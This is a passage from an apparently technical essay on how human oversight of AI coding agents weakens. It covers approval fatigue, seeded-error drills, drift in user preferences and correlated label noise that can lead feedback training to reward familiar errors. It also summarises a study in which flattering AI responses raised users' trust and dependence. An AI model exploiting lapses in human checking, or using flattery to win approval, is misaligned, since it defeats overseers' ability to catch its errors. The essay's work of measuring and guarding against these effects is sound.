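The experiment covers a single session, and tiredness may wear off overnight. Anthropic had earlier published more reassuring data on habits that develop over months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

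Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If people had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

The interruption rate is weak evidence of how many errors people catch. Users who have turned off prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so some of their interruptions may replace rejections. To tell whether users object more or less often overall, a team would have to count both. Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. If experienced users set longer tasks, they could interrupt more often per turn while watching a smaller share of the agent's actions.

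People also interrupt Claude for reasons that have little to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason: 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by users' experience, so impatience could explain part of the rise from 5% to 9%.

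Anthropic offers two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and everyone starts on step-by-step approval by default, so some of the shift may only reflect people changing a setting they never liked. The data also have a selection problem. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

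*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked the same developers about different kinds of checking. Of 203 developers who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's interpretation. But developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often let some type of action through without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

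Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't seem to compensate for it. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review, and no pair showed significantly less. Developers who granted more autonomy didn't use more safeguards either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

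The survey gives only limited support to the idea that this reliance is calibrated. Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive files. 21% often let agents read them without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools. Yet the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven action types. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% could include sensible adjustments that individual developers make between activities, so calibration is still possible. But developers don't share a strong common pattern of checking some activities more than others.

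All of this relies on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites eye-tracking evidence that reviewers' behaviour differs from their stated intentions. When code was labelled as written by a language model, developers looked at it for longer and changed their strategy, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall.

People probably check individual permission requests less as they receive more of them. It is still unclear whether experienced users catch fewer errors overall, because neither Anthropic study followed a known error from the prompt to the end of the task.

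A team can test whether experienced users of its product check less or just check differently by planting errors and counting how many are caught at the approval prompt and how many later. Suppose new users reject 20 of 100 planted errors at the prompt and catch 30 more before the work is finished. If experienced users reject only 5 of 100 at the prompt but catch 45 later, they check differently but just as well. If they catch only 20 later, their total is 25 instead of 50, and they check less. In the first case, the log still contains 95 approvals of wrong actions, compared with 80 for new users, so a label based only on approval has become less accurate although the users' work is no worse.

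### Running a seeded-error test

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this test for workplaces. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly adds mistakes to AI advice to see whether people reject it, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. A team that trains on user feedback can run the same kind of test to estimate *v*.

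**Choosing the errors.** Hunter and colleagues advise against mistakes that are too obvious or too small to matter. They define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, so an error that nobody could find unaided doesn't measure it. To check that people can find the errors, a team can warn a separate group that the session contains one. If the warned group catches 80% and ordinary users catch 20%, then *d* is about 0.8 and *a* about 0.25, assuming that the warned group examined everything and ordinary users are equally skilled.

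The best source of errors for testing whether users check a model's work is the model's own mistakes, such as changes that users accepted and later had to revert. Researchers can also instruct a model to make errors. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead, and it gave a convincing wrong answer to a medical question. But errors meant to mislead may be harder to spot than accidental ones.

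The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose 90% of a model's real errors are subtle and users catch 4% of those, while the other 10% are blatant and users catch 40%. Users then catch 7.6% of real errors overall, but a team that planted equal numbers of subtle and blatant errors would measure a rate of 22%.

**Preventing harm.** For a permission prompt, the product can change only the displayed text, not the underlying command, as in Anthropic's test. For code, it can show the faulty change in a disposable copy and restore the correct version as soon as the user decides. Users should agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. Hunter and colleagues note that unannounced tests during normal work are the most realistic and the riskiest. They recommend using a separate training environment when a team cannot be sure of stopping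 in time to prevent harm, for example because decisions are irreversible. The team must also keep every planted error and the user's response to it out of the training data, so that the next model does not learn from them.

The team should assign planted errors to users and positions at random. To measure the effect of session length, it can decide at the start whether an error will appear at the 5th or the 60th prompt, then compare only sessions that reached 60. Otherwise, it would compare everyone who started with the people who kept going. Each user should also get a matched harmless prompt in another session, because users who reject 3% of harmless prompts will reject some planted errors for reasons unrelated to the error. The test should include both omissions and wrong actions. Some errors should appear only in the finished work, because users who have turned on automatic approval never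 see a prompt.

**Recording the response.** Besides the decision, the team should record whether the user opened the details, how long the decision took, and whether they caught the error later. Time to decision helps separate *a* from *d*. If users approve planted and harmless prompts equally fast, in less time than it takes to read them, they probably aren't reading them. If they take longer on the planted ones but still approve them, they may have noticed something odd without understanding it, and a clearer prompt could help. Very long times are hard to interpret because the user may have stepped away.

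**Collecting enough trials.** For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number of independent trials is approximately:

n = 1.96² × v(1 − v) / m²

With *v* near 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 trials. The number depends heavily on the precision the team wants.

| Expected detection rate | ±1 point | ±2 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
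| 5% | 1,825 | 457 | 203 |
| 17% | 5,421 | 1,356 | 603 |
| 50% | 9,604 | 2,401 | 1,068 |

These numbers apply to each group that the team wants to estimate separately. Three levels of stakes and three session lengths make nine groups, which need 4,113 trials in total at a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points. A small team should choose fewer groups and include one that covers high-stakes outputs, where a missed error does the most harm.

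Several trials with one person give less information than the same number with different people. If a team plants five errors per user and the results from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + (4 × 0.2) = 1.8 times as many trials. That raises the total from 1,825 trials to 3,285, which requires 657 users. Catching one error also puts a user on guard. The calculation leaves out this effect, which is a good reason to plant only one error per person in each round.

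Detecting a large drop in *v* can take far fewer trials than estimating *v* precisely. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 103 trials in each of two periods give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 in each. So a team that tests a few hundred users every quarter will notice a sharp drop in checking but may miss a slow decline for a year or more.

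**Telling users afterwards.** Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing users after each drill, partly because people may over-correct and reject good advice, or move to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They also warn that staff may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment. Debriefed users become more alert than the rest, so each new round should use people who haven't recently been debriefed. The team should also use the same errors in every round and keep some users on the same checkpoint, so that a change in *v* doesn't just reflect harder errors or a better model.

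## Testing whether users have come to prefer the model's habits

A seeded-error test measures how many faults users miss, but it can't show why they stop objecting to things they notice. Suppose a coding assistant puts a comment above almost every line. In their first month, developers delete most of these comments, but a year later they keep nearly all of them. A training team that sees fewer edits in the log could easily conclude that users like the comments.

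There are at least four possible explanations. Developers may still dislike the comments but think deleting them isn't worth the time. Their standard may have changed, so that code without comments now looks unfinished to them. They may have found a workaround, such as a script that removes the comments later. Or the developers who hated the comments may have switched to another tool, while those who never minded them stayed.

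| Why objections stop | What users would choose if either version took no effort | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Repair costs too much | Code without the comments | Make removal a single keypress for some users |
| The user's standard has moved | Code with the comments | Compare the choices of new, experienced and former users |
| The user has a workaround | Code without the comments | Look at standing instructions, scripts and later edits |
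| Dissatisfied users have left | Remaining users choose comments, those who left don't | Look up how leavers edited the code before they left |

### Repair costs and workarounds

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, found that writers made fewer edits when they received short suggestions that were easy to accept than when they wrote alone. Matching the suggestions to each writer's style raised their use of AI text by about five percentage points and made them feel more strongly that the text was theirs. But it didn't significantly change how many edits they made, so a team that counted only edits would have missed an improvement that the writers noticed.

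To find out whether users are just tolerating a habit, a team can make it easier to undo for a random half of them. Suppose a model adds comments to its code, and 5% of developers delete them by hand, but 60% delete them when it takes one key. Then most of the developers in the first group who kept the comments did so because deleting them took effort. A button marked "remove comments" could itself suggest that something is wrong with them, so it's safer to show both versions and let the user pick either one with equal effort.

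Workarounds are harder to see because the user may apply them before or after the logged event. Some developers write a standing instruction, sent with every request, to leave out comments, and others put that preference into each prompt. The team can replay some of these requests without the instruction and ask the developers to choose between the results with and without it. If they still pick the version without comments, their taste hasn't changed. The instruction is also a better label than the user's later acceptance of the code, because the user has stated the preference directly.

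### Experiments on moved standards

If using a model has changed people's standards, the change should show up in judgements they make before they see the model's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this with a task in which people saw an array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. A group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

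A new group of 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 arrays alongside the network, answering each one before seeing the network's answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. Because they answered first, they could not have copied the network's answer to that array, so their own judgement must have shifted. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no reliable change, though those answers were also less biased than the network's. People were still working with the network when their judgement shifted, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows whether the bias lasts.

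Two other experiments show that such an effect can at least outlast the advice. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked students to classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave good advice except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten such samples, and students working alone misclassified 0.7. In the other experiment, participants who had used the AI kept making its errors after its help stopped.

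A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), shows the size of this lasting effect more clearly. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy got 29% of the problem samples wrong with its advice, and 19% after the researchers said they had disconnected it. Samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells were just as close, but the AI had classified those correctly, and the students got only 3% of them wrong on their own. The bias therefore lasted through the 25 unassisted samples at the end of the same session. It didn't clearly spread to samples split 50/50, where the students followed the direction of the AI's error 54% of the time, close to chance.

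Writing assistants can also change people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from a model instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

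The same experiment helps separate convenience from influence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the opinions in people's posts toward the model's view by 0.38 when they finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. Haste may explain part of the effect, but people who took their time also moved. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the model and 10% of those who agreed with it noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes in the same session, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

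In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) writes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, so it could not have been detected from a log of acceptances. In the second experiment, the researchers had measured attitudes weeks beforehand and could follow changes in the same people. Again, they measured only short-term effects after the writing task.

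Warning people about the bias made no difference in that second experiment, but in the tissue task, telling students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their errors while the AI was advising them. The tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason is that students can check the AI's advice against the sample, while writers have nothing so definite to check an argument against. If so, warnings will have little effect on matters of style.

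Studies of phrasing mostly show what people write while the model is helping them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled the Indian participants toward Western styles. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that assisted texts shared more words and structure with the AI's suggestion, especially when it was a complete answer rather than an outline. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. None of these results shows that the writers kept the style when they later wrote alone.

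Homogenisation isn't inevitable either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found none in students' essays, although essays by students with AI scored 8% higher for quality in the first session. It also cites a finding by Yakura and co-workers that exposure to language models shifts people's speech toward words typical of the models' output. Speech is stronger evidence than assisted writing, because people usually talk without a model suggesting the next phrase. But a change in speech doesn't show that people would reject code or text written differently.

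### Why a better update can draw complaints

Experienced users also learn where a model tends to fail. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, describe this as building a mental model of when to trust a system. They cite an example from Bansal and co-workers (2019), in which drivers learn when a car's autopilot is safe to use. An update that changes where the autopilot fails can make it dangerous to rely on that knowledge, even if the new version fails less often.

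Suppose an assistant gets 90 of every 100 tasks right, and all ten errors are in code that handles dates. Its users know this, so they check all the date code and fix the errors, and all 100 tasks end up right. An update then fixes the date code but introduces five errors in database queries, which nobody checks. The model now gets 95 tasks right instead of 90, but the user and model together get 95 right instead of 100. Users who run into the new errors will say, with good reason, that the update made things worse.

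Bansal and co-workers studied this problem in experiments. Later researchers take from them that an update can harm the combined performance of user and model if it fails where the old version was reliable. Bansal and co-workers also proposed a measure of the risk, called *backward trust compatibility*:

compatibility = tasks that both versions get right / tasks that the old version got right

In the example, both versions get the same 85 tasks right, so compatibility is 85/90, or 94%. Fixing the date code doesn't raise the score, because compatibility measures only whether users can still trust what worked before.

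Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, extended the idea to models that rank patients by risk. They take every pair in which one patient had the outcome and the other didn't, and ask how many of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly the new one still ranks correctly. They also derive a minimum. If *A* is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, compatibility can't fall below:

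(A_old + A_new − 1) / A_old

The same calculation applies to the share of tasks a model gets right. If the old model gets 90% right and the new one gets 95%, the new model will succeed on at least 94% of the tasks the old one got right. The update in the example is at that minimum, so it is as incompatible as it could be. The minimum approaches 100% as the new model's accuracy does, because a model that is never wrong can't introduce new errors.

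A team can train for compatibility directly. Ötles and colleagues added a penalty for misranking pairs of patients that the old model had ranked correctly, and tested it by predicting hospital deaths from intensive-care records. Compared with existing ways of selecting a model, this raised compatibility by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without significantly worsening the overall ranking. The gain is small, and the study didn't test clinicians working with the models.

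Träuble and colleagues studied stored predictions, such as the tags that let people search their photos. A new model may tag photos better on average but still break searches that a particular user relies on. They proposed replacing a tag only if the new one is sufficiently more likely to be right. For example, if introducing an error is ten times as bad as correcting one is good, the new tag must be more than ten times as likely to be right as the old one. On standard image collections, their method introduced far fewer new errors than alternatives, with competitive accuracy.

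Compatibility covers only errors, but users can also object to a change that introduces no errors. If the old version writes a loop and the new one writes an equally correct one-line expression, compatibility is perfect. A developer who has read a thousand of the assistant's loops may still reject the one-liner because it looks wrong. The unfamiliarity penalty, *f*, measures these rejections.

Acceptance rates can hide a real improvement if a new model's style makes users reject even a few more correct outputs. Suppose users reject half of all wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. They accept 90.5% of outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time, and should accept 92.75% from a new version that is right 95% of the time. But if the new version's style leads users to reject another 2.4% of its correct outputs, its acceptance rate is no higher than the old model's. If they reject another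 12%, acceptance falls to about 81%, and a team that looked only at this figure would discard the better model.

### Measuring the unfamiliarity penalty

To measure *f*, a team needs outputs it knows are correct. It can collect pairs of solutions to the same tasks, one in the model's usual style and one in a different style, and have automated tests and independent reviewers check both. Each user sees one solution from a pair, chosen at random, and accepts or rejects it. The team should not say which model wrote the solution, because users' beliefs about the source can affect their answers. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the rate of "more sad" answers in the last block was 55.3% when participants were told that the biased network was another person, compared with 61.4% when participants knew it was an AI.

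Suppose new and experienced users reject correct solutions at these rates:

| Users | Usual style | Different style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| Experienced | 5% | 17% | 12 points |

For experienced users, *f* is about 12 percentage points if the two styles are equally good. New users also reject the different style slightly more often, by about 2 points, perhaps because it is a little harder to read or because they have picked up a preference for the usual style from other assistants. The remaining 10 points are associated with experience. At these rates, a team needs about 280 judgements from different people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point gap.

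The comparison doesn't prove that experience caused the gap, because people who always liked the usual style may have been more likely to keep using the product. Random assignment can settle this, and *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* shows one way to do it. Participants were randomly assigned to an AI that reinforced gender stereotypes, one that challenged them or a neutral one. Their choices moved toward the bias of the AI they had, although they made those choices while it was helping them.

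A product team could assign each new user one of two equally accurate versions of a coding model, one that writes many comments and one that writes few. After eight weeks, all the users judge the same unlabelled solutions in both styles. If 70% of the first group prefer many comments but only 35% of the second do, the 35-point gap comes from the version they were assigned. The team would also need to test the people who quit during those weeks. Otherwise, each group could appear to have adopted its model's style just because the people who disliked it had left.

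For users who already have the old habit, the team has to wait until they have had time to adjust to the new style. It can move a random group to the new style, keep the others on the old one, and track how often each group rejects solutions known to be correct. Suppose the switched group's rejection rate jumps to 17% and falls to 6% over eight weeks, while the other group's stays at 5%. Then most of the initial objection was to the change itself, and an A/B test that ended after a week would have led the team to the wrong conclusion. If the rate stays at 17%, the new style may suit people less, or their old preference may be lasting.

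A falling rate could also mean that people have given up correcting the new style, so the team should repeat the test in which choosing either version takes one keypress. Both styles have to stay the same throughout, even if the company releases new checkpoints.

### Better taste or just habit

Users' standards can change for the better. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm was always correct, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A developer might likewise learn from an assistant to handle missing data, and then rightly reject code that doesn't.

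The clearest evidence that users' taste has improved would be that they prefer the same style whichever version they started with, and that this style works better by a measure they don't control. If developers from both the many-comments and few-comments groups come to prefer few comments, exposure to one model can't explain it. The team could then ask programmers who have never used the assistant to fix bugs in both kinds of code. If these programmers work faster and make fewer mistakes in the code with few comments, users have learned something useful. If each group prefers its own model's style and the outside programmers do equally well with both, users have just grown used to that style.

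An intermediate case arises because familiarity has practical value. A developer may understand code faster when it looks like the code they read every day, so rejecting an unfamiliar style can save time. The team can measure this by timing experienced users as they change code in both styles, then repeating the test a few weeks after switching to the new style. If the familiar style's advantage fades, it existed only because users were still learning the new one, and they shouldn't have to keep an inferior style because of it.

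Strong preference for a model or continued use of it doesn't show that its habits are good for users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and co-workers (2026), in which flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but increased their trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. A team that measured only how much people liked the model would have counted the flattery as an improvement.

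### Users who have left

The rejection rate can fall without anyone changing their mind if users who dislike the model's habits leave. Suppose 300 of a product's 1,000 users dislike a habit and reject 20% of outputs, while the other 700 reject 4%. If everyone uses the product equally, the overall rejection rate is 8.8%. If 200 of the 300 then leave, the rate falls to 6%. The remaining 800 users rejected 6% from the beginning, so a team that tracks the same users over time will see that their standards haven't changed.

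That comparison shows what caused the drop, but it doesn't include the leavers' opinions. Suppose 560 of the remaining 800 users, or 70%, prefer the model's usual style in a blind comparison. Among the original 1,000, the share could be from 56%, if none of the leavers prefer it, to 76%, if all do. The team can narrow this range by paying a random sample of leavers to judge the same solutions. It should also ask why they left, since people cancel for many reasons, such as price or a new job. Leavers with the strongest complaints may be more likely to reply, so the team should compare the earlier edits of those who replied with those of leavers who didn't.

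If departures rise just after a release changes the model's style, the style may be the cause, but a competitor may also have launched a better product that week. Random assignment gives stronger evidence. If the team randomly assigns users to two styles and 12% of one group leave within eight weeks, compared with 7% of the other, the difference is probably due to the style. The team should also count partial departures, such as a developer who keeps the assistant for small fixes but writes new features with another tool. The developer's account stays active, but the log no longer contains their judgement of how the model writes new features.

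## Calculating how missed errors become correlated label noise

The detection rate *v* and the unfamiliarity penalty *f* describe user behaviour. A short calculation shows how this behaviour affects the labels in one round of feedback.

### What users let through

Suppose a model gets 90% of its outputs right and users accept all of those. They accept a wrong output whenever they miss the fault, which happens with probability 1 − v. If *q* is the share of outputs that are correct, then:

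acceptance rate = q + (1 − q)(1 − v)

wrong share of accepted outputs = (1 − q)(1 − v) / acceptance rate

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Detection rate (v) | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 94.0% | 4.3% |
| 17% | 17 | 83 | 98.3% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 99.5% | 9.5% |

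The two lower detection rates are the early and late figures from Anthropic's test with planted commands, and the 60% figure is invented. These values are only an illustration, since developers may miss ordinary bugs at quite different rates.

The model is equally good in all three rows, yet acceptance rises and the share of errors in the training examples more than doubles. If the team trains the next version to imitate accepted outputs, careful users filter out enough errors that a model that is wrong 10% of the time learns from a set in which only 4.3% of examples are wrong. At a detection rate of 5%, 9.5% of the examples are wrong, so the model mostly learns to reproduce its usual output.

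Rejections also become rare, and they are the only labels here that mark an error. The team gets 60 per 1,000 outputs from careful users and 5 from careless ones. If the model improves until it is right 99% of the time and *v* stays at 5%, users correctly reject only one output in 2,000. Real users also reject some correct outputs because they misclick or change their minds. If they reject 1% of correct outputs, the third row contains 9 mistaken rejections and 5 justified ones.

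Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. A correct output receives 1 on average and a wrong one receives 1 − *v*, a gap of *v*. The model can learn to avoid an error only from this gap, which shrinks from 0.60 to 0.17 to 0.05 as users check less. At 0.05, a wrong output receives full reward 19 times out of 20. A larger penalty for rejection doesn't fix this, because it also magnifies every mistaken rejection. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar decline in checking outside Anthropic's experiment, with many people who review code by AI agents approving more of it over time and scrutinizing it less.

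### When a familiar error earns more than a correct answer

So far, the gap has shrunk but still favoured the correct output. The unfamiliarity penalty can reverse it. If users reject an unfamiliar correct output with probability *f*, its average reward is 1 − f. The gap between this output and a familiar error is then:

(1 − f) − (1 − v) = v − f

The familiar error earns more whenever *f* is greater than *v*. With *f* at 0.10, the results are:

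| Detection rate (v) | Reward for the familiar error | Reward for the unfamiliar correct output | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | The correct output |
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 | The correct output, narrowly |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | The error |

The unfamiliarity penalty is the same in every row, so training can go wrong just because users check less, even if they become no more hostile to new styles.

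This matters most when the model's usual answer is wrong. If the model can write an output that is both familiar and correct, that output scores 1.00 and beats both alternatives. But suppose a coding assistant nearly always stores dates without a time zone, and the correct version needs an extra argument that users rarely see. Some users delete the argument because it looks unnecessary, and few notice when it is missing. Training then makes the correct version rarer, and further rounds could make it look even stranger to users.

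*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this reversal, from the experiment with 2,784 annotators that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Annotators judged whether an "AI" had read the right greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact supplied the figures. Annotators caught 31% of the suggestions that broke the rules for a valid answer and accepted the other 69%. Only 21% of annotators accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

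If those decisions had been used as rewards, the errors would have received 0.69 and the correct answer 0.21. The comparison uses only one table for the correct answer, and people rejected that answer because they lacked background knowledge, not because it broke with a model habit. But the reward is calculated the same way whatever makes a correct output look wrong.

### Why more labels do not help

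A team with a weak signal would normally collect more data, but this helps less when users' labelling errors are correlated, because correlated errors don't fully average out. The benefit depends on the *pairwise correlation* ρ, which is 0 if two users' errors are independent and 1 if the two users always err together.

Take *n* labels for the same kind of output, each with variance σ². The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

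variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent labels, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated labels therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965). As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it.

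| Labels collected | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

At a correlation of 0.05, which sounds negligible, 1,000 labels are worth about 20. Collecting another 9,000 adds less than one.

Correlated labels can hide the gap in acceptance rates that training relies on. Suppose again that users accept all correct outputs and 95% of wrong ones. With 1,000 independent labels on wrong outputs, the standard error of the 95% acceptance rate is 0.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is easy to see. At ρ = 0.05, the standard error is 4.9 points, about as large as the gap. For example, users might catch 10% of one kind of error and almost none of another. The gap for the second kind is then close to zero, and asking more users like them won't widen it. If *f* exceeds *v*, even independent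 labels fail, because a larger sample only measures the wrong preference more precisely.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Researchers have measured ρ for panels of language models that judge text, which are easier to study than a product's users because every judge can label every item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

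Kohli tried combining the votes with methods that estimate each judge's error rates or give accurate judges more weight. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. A team that gives its best users more weight may also gain little if those users miss the same errors as everyone else.

Judges with a common origin tend to share more errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The study's 21 judge configurations were together worth about 2.6 independent votes. People who learned to program with the same assistant might also share more errors, but this is an untested guess.

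Ignoring the correlation also makes comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. They then tested whether one set of responses was better than another, first counting every vote as separate evidence and then counting each pair of responses only once. Only the first method found a significant difference in 28% of the comparisons on one type of task, and in at most 2% on two other types. An A/B test that counts every acceptance as a separate observation also risks overstating its certainty.

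Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. A product with a low average ρ could therefore still have a large group of users who all miss the same thing. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only when everyone's errors vary equally. People who approve everything, however, have a very different error pattern from people who check.

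### What noise-robust training assumes

A method for training on faulty labels can work for one kind of fault but fail on another. The kinds differ in what makes a wrong label more likely.

| Kind of noise | A wrong label is more likely when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the output matters | Users misclick on 5% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones |
| Class-dependent | The output belongs to a particular class, such as "wrong" | Users miss 83% of all errors but reject only 1% of correct outputs |
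| Output-dependent | The output has particular features | Users catch crashes but miss absent time zones |

Random noise is the least harmful. If users reverse their verdict 5% of the time whatever they are judging, correct outputs receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.90, but correct outputs still score higher on every kind of task.

Errors in usage-derived labels are at least class-dependent, since inattentive users mislabel wrong outputs far more often than correct ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the labels' value. A user who accepts everything unread still produces labels that are 90% accurate if the model is right 90% of the time. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which examines language models as annotators for social science, advises researchers to check the error rate within each class on a trusted sample rather than rely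 on average accuracy.

A team can correct class-dependent noise if it knows the rates and the labels are still better than random. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Natarajan and co-workers on a method for doing this with classifiers that sort examples into two classes. The method weights examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong. For accepted and rejected outputs, "better than random" means that users reject wrong outputs more often than correct ones. An unfamiliar correct output fails that condition exactly when *f* exceeds *v*.

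A simple version of the correction shows what goes wrong when *v* varies. If users catch 17% of errors on average and never reject a correct output, each rejection represents 1/0.17, or about 5.9, errors. The team therefore weights each rejection by that number. From 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the team gets 17 rejections, which count as 100 errors after weighting.

Suppose that half the errors are obvious and half are hidden, and that users catch 32% of the obvious ones and 2% of the hidden ones. They still catch 17% overall. The team gets 16 rejections for obvious errors and 1 for a hidden error. After weighting, these count as about 94 obvious errors and 6 hidden ones, although the true numbers are 50 and 50. The corrected total is right, but nearly all of the training goes toward the kind of error that users were already catching.

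The correction also goes out of date. If *v* falls from 17% to 5% and the team keeps the old weight, 100 errors produce 5 rejections, which the team counts as 29 errors.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that detection rates within a single task varied widely by type of error. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones, so time alone would not have been enough to identify doubtful approvals.

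Output-dependent noise doesn't have to be correlated across users. If database specialists miss interface faults and interface designers miss database faults, each group catches some of what the other misses. The noise becomes correlated when most users overlook the same features, as they may with a habit of the model.

### What annotators did with model suggestions

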